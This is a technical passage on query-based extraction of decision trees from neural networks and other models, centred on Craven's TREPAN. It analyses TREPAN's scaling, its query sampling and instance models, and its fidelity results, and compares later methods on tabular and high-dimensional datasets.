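These formulas do not include the number of units and weights in the network because Craven counts each membership query as one operation. A larger network only makes each query slower. A tree with 15 internal nodes has at most 31 nodes in total, so a minimum sample of 1,000 means at most 31,000 generated queries. For a fully connected network with a million weights, answering them takes about 31 billion multiplications, which a modern laptop can do in seconds.

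Craven also considers nearest-neighbour classifiers, which are slow because they compare each new input with every stored training example. Even with these, building the test still takes the most computation.

### What it means to say that TREPAN scales

Craven and Shavlik claim that TREPAN "scales well to large networks and problems with high-dimensional input spaces". Their evidence is that it produced small trees for networks with up to 40 hidden units, on problems with 13 to 64 features, but they report no running times. In *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining* (1997), they name two principal advantages of TREPAN, neither of which is scalability: it works on many kinds of model, and it gives the user fine control over the size of the tree.

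The computation per node grows polynomially with the number of features, whereas the searches through the rule space grew exponentially. But the n³ term still grows quickly. A greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 features, 784 times as many as the largest of the 1996 problems, so n³ is about 480 million times larger. The table shows the values of the formulas for 1,000 real-valued instances, ignoring constant factors.

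| Operations per node | 64 features | 50,176 features |
|---|---|---|
| Bound with m-of-n tests of any length | 1.0 × 10^12 | 5.1 × 10^20 |
| Building an m-of-n test with four conditions | 1.0 × 10^9 | 8.0 × 10^11 |
| Single-feature tests only, at depth 4 | 2.6 × 10^8 | 2.0 × 10^11 |

At a billion operations per second, the running time rises from 17 minutes to 16,000 years in the first row and from one second to 13 minutes in the second.

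The first row gives the cost if a test can grow until it includes almost every feature. In practice the search stops when no change improves the test, and on the 64-feature problem the tests in Craven and Shavlik's trees had 3.6 conditions on average. If a test has k conditions, applying it takes m·k operations and the search needs only k steps, so the cost is on the order of m²·n·k². As long as the tests stay short, this cost grows linearly with the number of features.

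On images, a test may need many pixels to separate the classes, because a single pixel usually reveals little about what a photograph shows. The search then either keeps adding conditions, with the computation required approaching that in the first row, or stops early with a test that separates the classes poorly.

The bound also covers only one node, so Craven extends it to the whole tree by treating the maximum number of nodes as a constant set by the user. The bound therefore limits TREPAN's running time but does not guarantee the fidelity of the tree it returns, which he treats as a separate question.

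TREPAN can finish within its polynomial bound and still return a tree with poor fidelity, as the parity function on 21 Boolean features shows. If TREPAN uses only single-feature tests and has a limit of 15, no path can test all 21 features. Changing any untested feature changes the class, so every leaf covers equally many "true" and "false" inputs. The tree's fidelity over all inputs is therefore exactly 50%, no better than always giving the same answer.

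## Choosing which inputs to query

The number of queries affects TREPAN's running time, but the choice of inputs also matters because it affects which tree TREPAN returns. At a node that only 26 training examples reach, 974 of the 1,000 labels belong to inputs that TREPAN generated, so these inputs largely determine which test it chooses. They also influence where the tree grows, because TREPAN uses both training examples and queries to estimate the share of inputs that reach a leaf. If most queries are inputs that never occur in real cases, TREPAN uses up its 15 or so tests on how the network behaves for those inputs.

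The simplest way to choose queries is to draw each feature uniformly from its range. With many features, almost none of these queries can end up where real cases fall. Suppose that real cases always fall in the middle half of every range. With two features, a quarter of the uniform draws land in that region. With 20 features, about one in a million do, and with 100, about one in 10^30.

Drawing each feature from its own observed distribution solves that problem but ignores how features depend on each other. Suppose 20 Boolean features form ten pairs, the two features in each pair are always equal in real data, and each feature is true half the time. A generator that draws the features separately gets every frequency right, but each pair is equal only half the time, and all ten pairs are equal in only one draw out of 1,024. A tree with 15 tests can need up to 31,000 queries, of which about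 30 would be inputs that could occur in real data.

### TREPAN's instance model

Craven accepts that a small tree often can't match the network on every input, so he wants it to match on the inputs that are likely to occur. TREPAN therefore draws its queries from an instance model.

For a discrete feature, the model records how often each value occurs in the training data. For a real-valued feature, it uses a kernel density estimate, which places a small bell curve on every training value and averages the curves:

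f(x) = (1/m) · Σ exp(−(x − μ_j)² / (2σ²)) / (σ · √(2π))

The sum runs over the m training examples, μ_j is the feature's value in example j, and σ is the width of each curve. TREPAN sets σ to 1/√m, so the width is 0.1 with 100 examples and 0.01 with 10,000. (This makes sense only if all features have similar ranges.)

The model treats the features as independent, but TREPAN partly corrects for this by re-estimating the distributions at nodes further down the tree, using only the training examples that reach them. In the example with ten pairs, suppose x1 and x2 form a pair and the tree tests x1. Every training example on the "true" branch also has x2 true, so the local model always sets x2 to true. It still samples the features in the other nine pairs independently until the path tests those pairs too. After tests on four pairs, six are still sampled this way, and one query in 64 is an input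 that could occur.

A local model also has less data behind it. TREPAN adopts one only if a statistical test shows that the examples at the node differ from those at the nearest ancestor with its own model. The test compares each feature that the path has not yet constrained, using a chi-squared test for discrete features and a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares two samples of numbers, for real-valued ones. One significant difference is enough. Because every extra feature is another chance of a false alarm, TREPAN applies the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of features. (Craven's footnote prints the fraction upside down.)

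This correction makes local models harder to adopt as the number of features grows. Take a node with 26 training examples below an ancestor with 421, and a Boolean feature that is true in half of the ancestor's examples. At a significance level of 5%, a test of this feature alone would detect a difference if the feature were true in 19 of the 26. With 100 features to compare, it would have to be true in 23.

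### Drawing an input that passes an m-of-n test

Even if the instance model is right, TREPAN's queries below an m-of-n test are biased, as the previous section showed with an example from Craven. In that example, x1 is uniform between 0.4 and 1, x2 is true half the time, and an input passes if x1 is below 0.6 or x2 is true. These conditions have probabilities of 1/3 and 1/2. TREPAN picks one condition to force, with chances proportional to their probabilities, so it forces "x1 below 0.6" with probability 2/5 and "x2 true" with probability 3/5. It then draws the other feature without restriction.

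The calculated probability that x2 is true is therefore 3/5 + 2/5 · 1/2 = 0.8, but the correct probability is 0.75. An input with x1 above 0.4 fails the test only if x1 is at least 0.6 and x2 is false, which has a probability of 2/3 · 1/2 = 1/3. So 2/3 of the inputs with x1 above 0.4 pass. x2 is true in 1/2 of the inputs with x1 above 0.4, all of which pass, so the probability that x2 is true in an input that passes is (1/2) / (2/3) = 0.75.

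| Inputs that reach the node | Correct share | TREPAN's share |
|---|---|---|
| x1 below 0.6 and x2 true | 25% | 40% |
| x1 below 0.6 and x2 false | 25% | 20% |
| x1 at least 0.6 and x2 true | 50% | 40% |

The errors are modest here but can be much larger for longer tests. If the test is "at least 5 of 10" and the ten features are independent and each true half the time, 39% of the inputs that pass have exactly five true features, and the average is 6.0. TREPAN forces five features to be true and leaves the other five random, so only 3% of its queries have exactly five true features, and the average is 7.5. On the other branch, it forces six features to be false, which lowers the average number of true features from 3.4 to 2.0. Both sets of queries contain too few inputs that only just pass or fail. Sampling inputs without forcing any features and discarding those that fail the test would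 be exact and take little computation here, because 62% of all inputs pass.

### What changed when Craven altered the queries

To measure how much the queries contribute, Craven compared TREPAN with three altered versions on six classification problems. One version estimated the instance model only once, at the root. Another drew its queries uniformly. The third learned only from the training examples, labeled by the network. Craven grew trees of up to 31 tests and measured fidelity on held-out examples after adding each test, averaging the results over a cross-validation run.

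| Problem | Uniform queries | No new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Protein-coding DNA | no clear loss | little difference |
| Heart disease | worse | worse |
| Pronunciation of English (NETtalk) | worse | worse |
| Promoters | no clear loss | worse |
| Telephone faults | much worse | better |
| Congressional votes | no clear loss | little difference |

Without new inputs, the trees for heart disease and promoters often became less faithful as they grew, which is expected when tests are chosen using only a few examples. The training set for the protein-coding problem was so large that extra inputs added little.

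On the telephone problem, by contrast, querying new inputs lowered TREPAN's fidelity from over 95% to 89.3%. Craven attributes the drop to misleading queries, because the instance model ignores the many known dependencies among the telephone features. Uniform queries, which also ignore how often each value occurs, lowered fidelity further. On this problem, fidelity fell as the training inputs became less like real cases.

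Local models made almost no difference on any problem. Craven suggests that they may not have improved the estimates, or that better estimates may not have mattered. The telephone problem is evidence against the second explanation, because the poor instance model clearly did harm there. A local model can capture only dependencies that involve features already tested on the path, and the strict Bonferroni threshold may have excluded some local models.

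Some later comparisons use the name TREPAN for a method that makes no extra queries. Lal and Mithal call one of their baselines a simple version of TREPAN, but it fits a tree to the training data relabelled by the network, as Craven's version without new inputs does. Their results therefore show the effect of the network's labels but not of extra queries.

### Querying real cases without labels

One way to avoid unrealistic queries is to use real inputs. These are often plentiful even when labels are scarce, and extraction doesn't need true labels because it uses the network's outputs. Craven gives the examples of uncharacterised DNA sequences and a robot's stored sensor readings. A simulator of the problem could also supply inputs. All of these sources preserve the dependencies between features without anyone having to model them.

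Getting enough inputs at the deeper nodes is difficult. If 1% of cases reach a node, collecting 1,000 inputs there takes a pool of about 100,000. A balanced tree with four levels of tests needs only about 16,000 to supply 1,000 to each of its 16 leaves. But TREPAN expands the tree where it disagrees with the network, and few cases may reach those nodes.

In *Pedagogical Rule Extraction to Learn Interpretable Models*, Arzamasov, Jochum and Böhm (2021) compared many sources of queries, including unlabelled data, which they reported was useful. Unlike Craven, they mainly wanted to learn accurate rules from small datasets, so they cared more about accuracy than fidelity. They trained a strong model first and had it label extra inputs.

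### Keeping related features together

If there are no spare cases, a generator has to produce inputs that preserve the dependencies between features. Arzamasov and colleagues list 21 earlier black-box methods. Seven use only the existing data, four draw inputs uniformly, and four, including TREPAN, estimate a separate distribution for each feature. Few of the 21 try to model features jointly.

Arzamasov and colleagues tested generators on 30 datasets with real-valued features, using training sets of 100 or 400 examples and 25 random splits. Random forests and boosted trees, which both combine many decision trees, labelled the inputs. When the extracted rules had to stay short, most generators from earlier work did not make the rules more accurate on average. Several generators not previously used for rule extraction did, and the researchers also found them competitive at explaining the original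 model.

One of the borrowed generators is SMOTE, a technique for creating extra examples of a rare class. It picks a training example and one of its nearest neighbours, then draws each feature at random between the two examples' values. If two real-valued features are always equal in the data, a new point between (0.2, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.3) may be (0.22, 0.29). The features are no longer equal, but they stay close. Without the restriction to neighbouring values, separate draws could produce (0.1, 0.9).

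In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) fit a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the training data. Each component describes a cluster of cases, with its own mean and spread for every feature. Features are independent within a cluster but can be correlated across the whole mixture, because their means and spreads depend on the cluster.

The trees use only single-feature tests, so the path to a node sets a lower and an upper limit on each feature. The algorithm can therefore sample exactly from the part of the mixture that reaches the node. It computes how much of each cluster lies within the limits, adjusts the clusters' weights to match, picks a cluster using those weights, and draws each feature from that cluster's bell curve, cut off at the limits. For example, if two equally common clusters have means of 0 and 4 for x1, each with a standard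 deviation of 1, then 2.3% of the first cluster and 97.7% of the second pass the test "x1 above 2". Almost all queries at that node come from the second cluster, so their other features also take values typical of it.

Bastani and colleagues prove that as the number of queries grows, the extracted tree converges to the tree that the same algorithm would build from unlimited queries. The proof does not specify how many queries are enough, and the tree from unlimited queries may itself match the network poorly. More queries also do not correct errors in the mixture.

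Their experiments included a random forest that predicts diabetes risk from 384 features, with 404 training patients and 1,000 queries for each estimate. At every tree size they tried, their trees matched the forest better than those built by CART, which doesn't generate inputs, or by the "born-again" algorithm. The born-again algorithm drew from the same mixture but kept only the draws that happened to reach a node, so it ran short of new inputs deeper in the tree. Their advantage over it shows the value of drawing inputs directly for each node.

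The diabetes result is weaker evidence about the mixture itself. Each cluster needs a mean and a variance for all 384 features, or 768 numbers, which is more than the number of patients available to estimate them. The forest was also a poor predictor, with an F1 score of 0.24 against the true outcomes. (F1 combines the share of predicted high-risk cases that are right with the share of actual high-risk cases found, and 1 is perfect.)

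The gains over CART were small on neural networks, all of which had at most 34 features. Fidelity, measured as an F1 score against the network's own answers, was 0.956 versus CART's 0.949 for breast cancer, 0.997 versus 0.964 for skin diseases, and 0.842 versus 0.820 for prostate cancer.

A Gaussian mixture is a simple generative model. More powerful ones, such as those that produce realistic photographs, could capture dependencies that no small mixture can. However, there would usually be no exact way to draw an input from them that satisfies every test on a path, so one would have to generate a large pool and sort it, as with unlabelled data. The pool could grow without limit, but every query would require generating an input, and that input would reflect any mistakes the generator makes.

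Some recent explanation tools choose inputs much more simply. *ReasonX* (2026) describes a tool that answers questions about a decision tree. To explain a whole neural network, the tool fits the tree to existing data labeled by the network. It generates new inputs only to explain a single decision, by sampling around that case.

*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) also samples around one case, but draws points directly from its neighbourhood. LIME instead samples the whole feature space and gives more weight to nearby points. With many features, hardly any of the sampled points are nearby, so most are wasted, the same problem that limited the born-again algorithm.

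### Querying where the network is unsure

A realistic query can still be uninformative. If the network classifies a case and everything around it with high confidence, another label there does little to locate the boundary between classes. Active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples to have labelled, concentrates on uncertain cases instead.

*Active learning-based pedagogical rule extraction* (Junqué de Fortuny and Martens, 2015) applies this idea in an algorithm called ALPA. ALPA finds the training examples on which the model is least confident, generates new points around them, and has the model label these points. Any rule or tree learner can then train on the enlarged dataset. In tests on 25 datasets, with neural networks, support vector machines and random forests as the models, the extracted rules were significantly more accurate and more faithful to the model than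 those of traditional rule learners.

Those tests don't compare ALPA with TREPAN or any other extraction method. Arzamasov and colleagues also object that the study didn't limit the size of the rule sets or tune the rule learners it used for comparison. An untuned learner may overfit, which makes it easier to outperform.

ALPA needs a confidence score from the model, but a membership query returns only a class. Concentrating queries near the boundary also makes the sample unrepresentative of real cases. If half of the queries lie near a boundary that only 5% of real cases come close to, the share of queries that reach a leaf does not estimate the share of real cases that reach it. An algorithm that expands leaves in TREPAN's order would need a separate, representative sample to estimate the shares of real cases.

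### How many queries make a tree repeatable

Because the queries are random, repeating an extraction on the same network may give a different tree. A different test near the root can change everything below it. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the diabetes forest and compared them in pairs, counting how many corresponding nodes had the same feature and threshold. With 2,000 queries, 52% matched, compared with 22% for the born-again algorithm. With 20,000 queries, the figures rose to 67% and 25%.

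Zhou and Hooker proposed a way to choose the number of queries in *Interpreting Models via Single Tree Approximation* (2016). Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, developed it further. Their algorithm creates queries by adding a little random noise to real training examples, and scores tests by the Gini index, which, like information gain, measures how well a test separates the classes. At each node, it compares the best test with every alternative and estimates the probability that a fresh set of queries would favour a different one. If this probability, p, exceeds a limit α, the algorithm increases the number of queries from n to about

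n · (z_α / z_p)²

where z_p is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. For example, if p is 0.3 after 1,000 queries and the limit is 0.1, then z_p is 0.52 and z_α is 1.28, so the algorithm needs about 6,000 queries. The number grows with the inverse square of the gap between the two tests. Halving the gap quadruples the number of queries, and an exact tie would take infinitely many, so the user has to set a cap.

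Zhou and colleagues set the cap at 500,000 per node and extracted 100 trees from the same random forest for each of eight datasets. They compared these with trees from a fixed sample nine times the size of the training set, drawn once at the root. Two trees counted as the same only if every feature and threshold matched. These are five of the eight:

| Dataset | Features | Different trees, fixed sample | Different trees, adaptive sample | Copies of the most common adaptive tree |
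|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression questionnaire | 88 | 100 | 6 | 86 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 99 | 6 | 69 |
| Climate-model crashes | 18 | 100 | 4 | 86 |
| White wine quality | 11 | 100 | 25 | 30 |
| Cars | 6 | 70 | 41 | 13 |

With the fixed sample, all 100 trees for the depression questionnaire were different, while the adaptive method gave the same tree 86 times. The least stable results came from the dataset with the fewest features, so stability does not depend mainly on the number of features. More features can create more near ties, but six features can produce them too.

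Fidelity was about the same for the trees from both kinds of sample and those from CART, which all agreed with the forest roughly 80% of the time or more. High fidelity therefore doesn't show that another run would choose the same features. That may not matter to someone who only wants a readable substitute for the model. But if the tree tests blood pressure at the root in one run and age in the next, neither result is good evidence about which feature the model relies on.

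Stability requires many queries. The trees had up to 31 tests, so at the cap an extraction could take 15.5 million queries, 500 times the maximum of 31,000 for a 15-test TREPAN tree with a minimum sample of 1,000. Zhou and colleagues used only random forests, although their test for choosing between splits works with any classifier. That test accounts only for the randomness of the queries, so training the model again on new data could still lead to a different tree.

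*Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) presents TREPAC, which uses the theory of "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning to calculate how many queries are needed to keep the error below a chosen limit with a chosen probability. This guarantee applies to inputs from the distribution that supplied the queries, so it may not hold for real cases if that distribution is unrealistic.

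*RuleMatrix* (2018) reports that, on three datasets, more samples generally made the extracted rule lists more faithful but also much longer. Its procedure therefore starts with a small sample and increases it until fidelity is good enough or the list grows too long, for example beyond 60 rules. TREPAN can use more queries without producing an overly large tree because the user limits the tree's size directly.

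### What realistic queries can miss

Realistic queries can't show which of two inputs the network uses if those inputs always match in the data. In the example with ten pairs, suppose that the network's answer depends only on x1, and that x2 always equals x1 in the data. A tree that tests x2 instead has perfect fidelity on every realistic input. More realistic queries can't reveal the mistake, because x1 and x2 always separate the classes equally well. A single unrealistic query, with x1 true and x2 false, shows which of them the network uses.

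The difference can matter in practice. If every patient with a certain condition at one hospital receives the same drug, a network trained there might learn to rely on either the drug or the condition. At a hospital that prescribes a different drug for that condition, a tree that uses the wrong input no longer matches the network's predictions.

Craven considers uniform queries reasonable for someone who wants equal fidelity across the whole input space. His experiments could not show this advantage because the test examples came from the same source as the training data. A fair test would also measure fidelity on unusual inputs.

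*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes a similar point more generally. It treats an explanation as an estimate from a finite number of queries and includes the distribution of those queries in the definition of the task. On this view, extracting a tree with realistic queries and extracting one with uniform queries are different tasks, even on the same network, and each tree's fidelity is defined only relative to a specified set of inputs.

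Uniform queries are still a poor way to explore unusual inputs when there are many features, because even a large sample covers so little of the space that it can easily miss a small region where the network behaves differently. Adding noise to real examples, as Zhou and colleagues do, is a compromise. In their experiments, a discrete feature had a 1/7 chance of moving to a neighbouring value. Applied to the ten pairs, this would separate x1 and x2 in about 24% of queries, enough to tell which one the network uses. All ten pairs would stay intact in 6% of queries, compared with 0.1% when a generator draws every feature separately. But the queries would stay fairly close to the real examples, so they would reveal little about how the network treats cases that differ from these in most features.

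## Test results for query-based extraction on larger problems

Craven tested TREPAN most fully in his thesis. He applied it to networks for six classification problems, to a network that predicts exchange rates, and to one that controls elevators. He also altered the queries on the six classification problems. Other researchers have since learned trees from models with up to 190,991 features and from language models.

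### Six classification problems

The six tasks are to predict stress in English words from their spelling (NETtalk), diagnose heart disease, predict a US representative's party from their votes, diagnose faults on telephone lines, recognise promoters in DNA, and recognise protein-coding regions in DNA. Craven chose these problems because networks outperform decision trees on them, which is when extraction is worthwhile. The results therefore don't show how TREPAN performs on problems where a tree learned directly from the data works as well as a network.

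Most of the networks had one hidden layer of 5 to 40 units. For the telephone problem, Craven used ensembles of 20 networks. TREPAN considered at least 10,000 instances at each node, counting training examples and queries, and could grow a tree with up to 31 tests. A tree with 31 tests has 63 nodes, so one extraction could take about 630,000 queries. TREPAN then returned the tree that best matched the network on a held-out tenth of the training data.

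| Problem | Features | Network parameters | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Tests in TREPAN's tree | Conditions in those tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NETtalk | 7 | 2,342 | 87.2% | 80.9% | 83.9% | 91.0% | 26.2 | 68.8 |
| Heart disease | 13 | 267 | 84.5% | 74.6% | 83.2% | 96.0% | 10.7 | 24.4 |
| Congressional votes | 15 | 673 | 92.2% | 89.7% | 91.3% | 96.8% | 11.5 | 29.7 |
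| Telephone faults | 23 | 10,839 | 65.3% | 60.7% | 63.3% | 89.3% | 9.5 | 26.3 |
| Promoters | 57 | 2,277 | 90.6% | 85.0% | 87.4% | 89.1% | 11.7 | 105.5 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 64 | 2,641 | 94.1% | 90.4% | 93.1% | 94.1% | 9.0 | 70.5 |

All figures are averages over a cross-validation run. On every problem, TREPAN's trees were more accurate than those C4.5 learned directly from the data, and the difference was statistically significant on four. On NETtalk, TREPAN's trees were significantly less accurate than those from an improved version of ID2-of-3, a program that learns m-of-n trees from the data. The ID2-of-3 trees reached 85.3% accuracy, with 137 tests on average. Craven attributes TREPAN's lower accuracy on NETtalk largely to the limit of 31 tests.

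TREPAN's trees were simpler than C4.5's on some problems and more complex on others. For protein-coding DNA, TREPAN used 9 tests and C4.5 used 153. For promoters, C4.5 used 7 tests, each on a single feature, while TREPAN used 11.7 tests containing 105.5 conditions.

Craven and Shavlik published results for four of these problems earlier in 1996, with at least 1,000 instances per test and at most 15 tests. Fidelity was 94.1% for heart disease, 85.7% for promoters, 92.4% for protein-coding DNA and 95.9% for votes. The thesis figures are 0.9 to 3.4 points higher. The largest gain was on promoters, where the number of conditions in the tree also rose the most, from 23.8 to 105.5.

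Longer tests also take more time to build. On the protein-coding problem, the average test grew from 3.6 conditions to 7.8, and the minimum sample was ten times larger. All the features in this problem are discrete, so there are no thresholds to try, and the computation needed to build a test grows in proportion to the sample size and the square of the number of conditions. Each node therefore took very roughly 47 times as much computation, for a gain of 1.7 points in fidelity.

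### Comparing fidelity with a baseline

On the protein-coding problem, TREPAN's tree agrees with the network on 94.1% of test cases. But two classifiers that are usually right also usually agree, even if neither learned from the other.

The accuracies of the network and C4.5's tree limit how often the two can agree. The network is wrong on 5.9% of cases and the tree on 9.6%. With two classes, they disagree exactly when one is wrong and the other is right. If they are never wrong on the same case, they disagree on 5.9 + 9.6 = 15.5% of cases. If the tree is wrong wherever the network is, they disagree on only 9.6 − 5.9 = 3.7%. So C4.5's tree, which learned nothing from the network, agrees with it on between 84.5% and 96.3% of cases. TREPAN's 94.1% lies inside this range.

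If C4.5's tree and the network made mistakes independently, they would agree on 85.6% of cases. The true figure is probably higher, because cases that are hard for one classifier are often hard for the other.

The same limits apply to the other problems, including the two with more than two classes:

| Problem | Possible agreement between C4.5's tree and the network | TREPAN's fidelity |
|---|---|---|
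| NETtalk | 68.1% to 93.7% | 91.0% |
| Heart disease | 59.1% to 90.1% | 96.0% |
| Congressional votes | 81.9% to 97.5% | 96.8% |
| Telephone faults | 26.0% to 95.4% | 89.3% |
| Promoters | 75.6% to 94.4% | 89.1% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 84.5% to 96.3% | 94.1% |

The heart disease figures prove that TREPAN's tree matches the network better than C4.5's tree does, but the figures for the other problems don't. TREPAN may well do better on those too, since it learns from the network's answers. Showing this would require counting how often C4.5's tree and the network agree on the test cases, which Craven doesn't report.

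TREPAN's trees reproduce 58% of their networks' mistakes on the protein-coding problem, 59% on promoters, 85% on votes and 91% on heart disease. These shares are calculated from the error and disagreement rates. On the protein-coding problem, for example, the network is wrong on 5.9% of cases, the tree is wrong on 6.9%, and they disagree on 5.9%, so both must be wrong on (5.9 + 6.9 − 5.9) / 2 = 3.45% of cases, which is 58% of the network's mistakes. The heart-disease tree is a fairly good guide to where its network fails. The protein-coding tree gives the right answer on two in five of the cases its network gets wrong, so it can't explain those mistakes.

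### Why larger trees barely helped on promoters

Allowing a larger tree raised fidelity steadily on NETtalk but hardly at all on promoters. Craven's explanation is that the promoter networks give significant weight to many of the 57 DNA positions, so a tree has to be fairly large to describe them.

An idealised case shows how severe this problem can be. Suppose a network has 57 Boolean features with equal weights and outputs "true" when at least 29 are true. If each feature is true half the time, independently of the others, a test of one feature agrees with the network on 55% of inputs. The test "at least 15 of 29", which uses just over half the features, agrees on about 75%. A single m-of-n test needs about 50 of the 57 features to reach the 89% agreement that TREPAN achieved on promoters. The real networks had unequal weights, so TREPAN could gain more from the most important positions,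 but many other positions still contributed a little each.

Hidden layers were not the main reason for the difficulty, because some of the promoter networks had none. Craven doesn't list the individual networks, but the number without a hidden layer can be calculated from his averages. Each network had 228 input units and one output unit, so the average total of 238.5 units includes an average of 9.5 hidden units. A network with h hidden units has 230·h + 1 parameters, and one without a hidden layer has 229. The reported average of 2,277.2 parameters is possible only if four of the ten networks had no hidden layer. Each of these four was a single unit, the simplest kind of network, yet a person would still struggle to read a tree that matched it closely.

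M-of-n tests helped. On promoters, a tree with one m-of-n test matched the networks better than much larger trees that tested one feature at a time. The order in which TREPAN expanded the leaves mattered much less, since fidelity stayed almost the same on all six problems when Craven made it grow the tree one level at a time. He suggests that networks like the promoter ones may need a description other than a decision tree.

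Larger trees also helped little on the telephone problem, but there the unrealistic queries were at least part of the reason, since TREPAN did better without them.

### Networks trained without extraction in mind

Craven applied TREPAN to a network that Andreas Weigend and colleagues had already trained to predict the exchange rate between the US dollar and the German mark. The network had 69 input features and 15 hidden units, but pruning during training left connections from only 20 of the features. The network predicts the size of the next day's change, but Craven used TREPAN to describe only whether the prediction was up or down.

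The extracted tree had 5 tests with 14 conditions in total and agreed with the network on about 80% of the test days. The first test alone came close to that figure, and adding more tests hardly changed the agreement.

| Method | Accuracy on 216 test days | Tests in tree |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the same direction as the day before | 52.8% | none |
| C4.5, all 69 features | 52.8% | 103 |
| C4.5, the network's 20 features | 54.6% | 53 |
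| ID2-of-3, all 69 features | 59.3% | 78 |
| TREPAN | 60.6% | 5 |
| Network | 61.6% | none |

TREPAN's tree was right on 131 days and the network on 133. *Understanding Time-Series Networks*, a journal article on the same network, claims that the tree equals the network in accuracy and that trees learned directly from the data do not. The test set is too small to support the second claim firmly. None of the differences in accuracy is significant at the 5% level, and ID2-of-3 was right on only three fewer days than TREPAN. The trees differ much more clearly in size than in accuracy.

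The network's predictions were often close to zero, where a tiny difference turns "up" into "down". Craven found that the tree mostly reproduced the network's larger predictions. Trading on the tree's predictions and trading on the network's would also have produced very similar profits and losses. So the 80% figure may understate how well the tree captures the predictions that matter most to a trader.

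The elevator network, which Crites and Barto had trained to control the cars in a simulated ten-storey building, showed a similar pattern. It uses 31 features, such as which buttons people have pressed and where the other cars are, to decide whether a car should stop or continue. TREPAN learned from 16,623 of the network's decisions, all made while passengers were travelling only downwards, and produced a tree with 4 tests and 14 conditions.

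The tree agreed with the network on 89.4% of decisions under new downward traffic. Agreement was 90.8% when some passengers also travelled up, and 91.9% with twice as many travelling up. It therefore held under conditions absent from the training data. Most disagreements occurred in states where the network rated stopping and continuing about equally.

Craven also doesn't report how often the network chose to continue, so these figures lack a baseline. If it continued in 85% of states, for example, a tree that always continued would match it 85% of the time. He measured only the tree's agreement with the network, so we don't know how long passengers would wait if the tree controlled the cars.

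### What Craven's tests show about scaling

TREPAN works on problems that are too large for exhaustive methods. There are about 2 × 10^34 possible sequences of 57 DNA letters and 7 × 10^39 conjunctive rules about them. TREPAN described the promoter networks with about a dozen tests, although some of the tests were long.

But Craven himself says that his experiments evaluate scalability only indirectly, by including some problems with many possible inputs and some large networks. No experiment varied the number of features or the size of the network while keeping everything else the same. He also reports no running times.

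The six problems differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show reliably how the number of features affects fidelity. Fidelity was higher with 64 features than with 7, but the 64-feature problem had 20,000 examples and two classes, while the 7-feature problem had 5,438 examples and five classes. The promoter problem had almost as many features as the protein-coding problem but only 468 examples, and its fidelity was five points lower.

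Craven's promoter networks could have directly tested whether network size affects fidelity. They were all trained for the same task, and the averages and standard deviations he reports imply that their hidden layers ranged from 0 to 40 units. But he reports only the average fidelity across these networks. One could test the effect of the number of features just as simply, by adding irrelevant features to a problem, retraining the network, and measuring how fidelity and running time change.

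The networks are also small by current standards. The telephone ensembles had about 11,000 parameters, compared with ResNet's 50 million. A larger network mainly makes each query slower, but it may also compute a more complicated function. Dao and Lee describe tree extraction as hard to scale because the trees for deep networks become complex.

### Tables with hundreds or thousands of features

Bastani and colleagues used 1,000 queries per estimate to learn trees from the diabetes forest, which has 384 features. They also tried decision sets, but the algorithm for learning them did not scale to this problem, probably because of the hundreds of features. Trees with 15 tests matched the forest substantially better than did rule lists, in which the first rule that applies decides the class.

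A study with 46 graduate students who knew machine learning also tested whether people could use the results. Participants answered questions about the extracted descriptions, and the trees were at least as easy to interpret as the alternatives. This measures ease of interpretation more directly than counting tests and conditions does, although these students were better prepared than most users would be.

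Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues ran a black-box baseline alongside ECLAIRE on a neural network of similar width. The baseline reached 93% fidelity with 22 rules on a breast-cancer task with 1,000 features.

In *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data*, Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2020) used datasets with between 1,682 and 190,991 features. They note that most rule-extraction research had used datasets with at most about 50. Their datasets had one feature for each film a person might watch, product they might buy or word a text might contain, so nearly all features are zero for any one case.

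They trained a logistic regression on each dataset, equivalent to a single logistic unit with one weight per feature. They labelled the existing cases with the model's predictions and used CART to learn a tree of depth five or less, which gives at most 32 rules. They generated no new inputs, so the size of each dataset, from 943 to 137,806 cases, limited the number of labels.

They adjusted each model so that its share of positive answers matched the share of positive cases in the training data. A rule that always gives the more common answer would therefore agree with the model about as often as the more common class occurs in the data. The last column of the table is the difference between the tree's fidelity and this baseline.

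| Data and task | Features | Always the more common class | Tree | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films watched, gender (MovieLens 100K) | 1,682 | 71.1% | 72.4% | 1.4 |
| Films watched, gender (MovieLens 1M) | 3,883 | 71.7% | 75.5% | 3.8 |
| Tweets about airlines, sentiment | 5,183 | 83.9% | 90.5% | 6.7 |
| Facebook likes, gender | 5,357 | 67.6% | 75.1% | 7.5 |
| Films watched, gender (Yahoo) | 11,915 | 71.1% | 77.3% | 6.2 |
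| Supermarket purchases, age group | 23,719 | 54.8% | 68.7% | 14.0 |
| News posts, whether about atheism | 41,356 | 95.8% | 96.4% | 0.6 |
| Dating-site ratings, gender | 166,353 | 55.5% | 77.2% | 21.7 |
| Flickr pictures, popularity | 190,991 | 63.1% | 63.2% | 0.1 |

The highest fidelity in the table, 96.4% for news posts, is barely better than always answering "not about atheism". The tree's F1 score against the model's answers, which ignores posts that both the tree and the model label negative, is only 0.33. On the Flickr data, the tree's fidelity is barely above the baseline, and its F1 score is 0.008.

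The dating-site result should be treated with caution because some of the figures for that dataset can't be right. For another set of rules, Ramon and colleagues report an accuracy of 99.63% and a fidelity of 93.12% to a model with an accuracy of 82.71%. Two classifiers with those accuracies can agree on at most 83.1% of cases.

Even without that row, the gain doesn't fall steadily as the number of features rises. It depends more on whether a few features apply to many cases. In the Flickr data, about 0.01% of the entries are non-zero, so a typical feature is present in about 10 of the 100,000 pictures. A tree of depth five has at most 31 tests. If each one checks a typical feature, at most 310 pictures, or 0.3%, contain any of the tested features, and the tree has to treat all the others alike.

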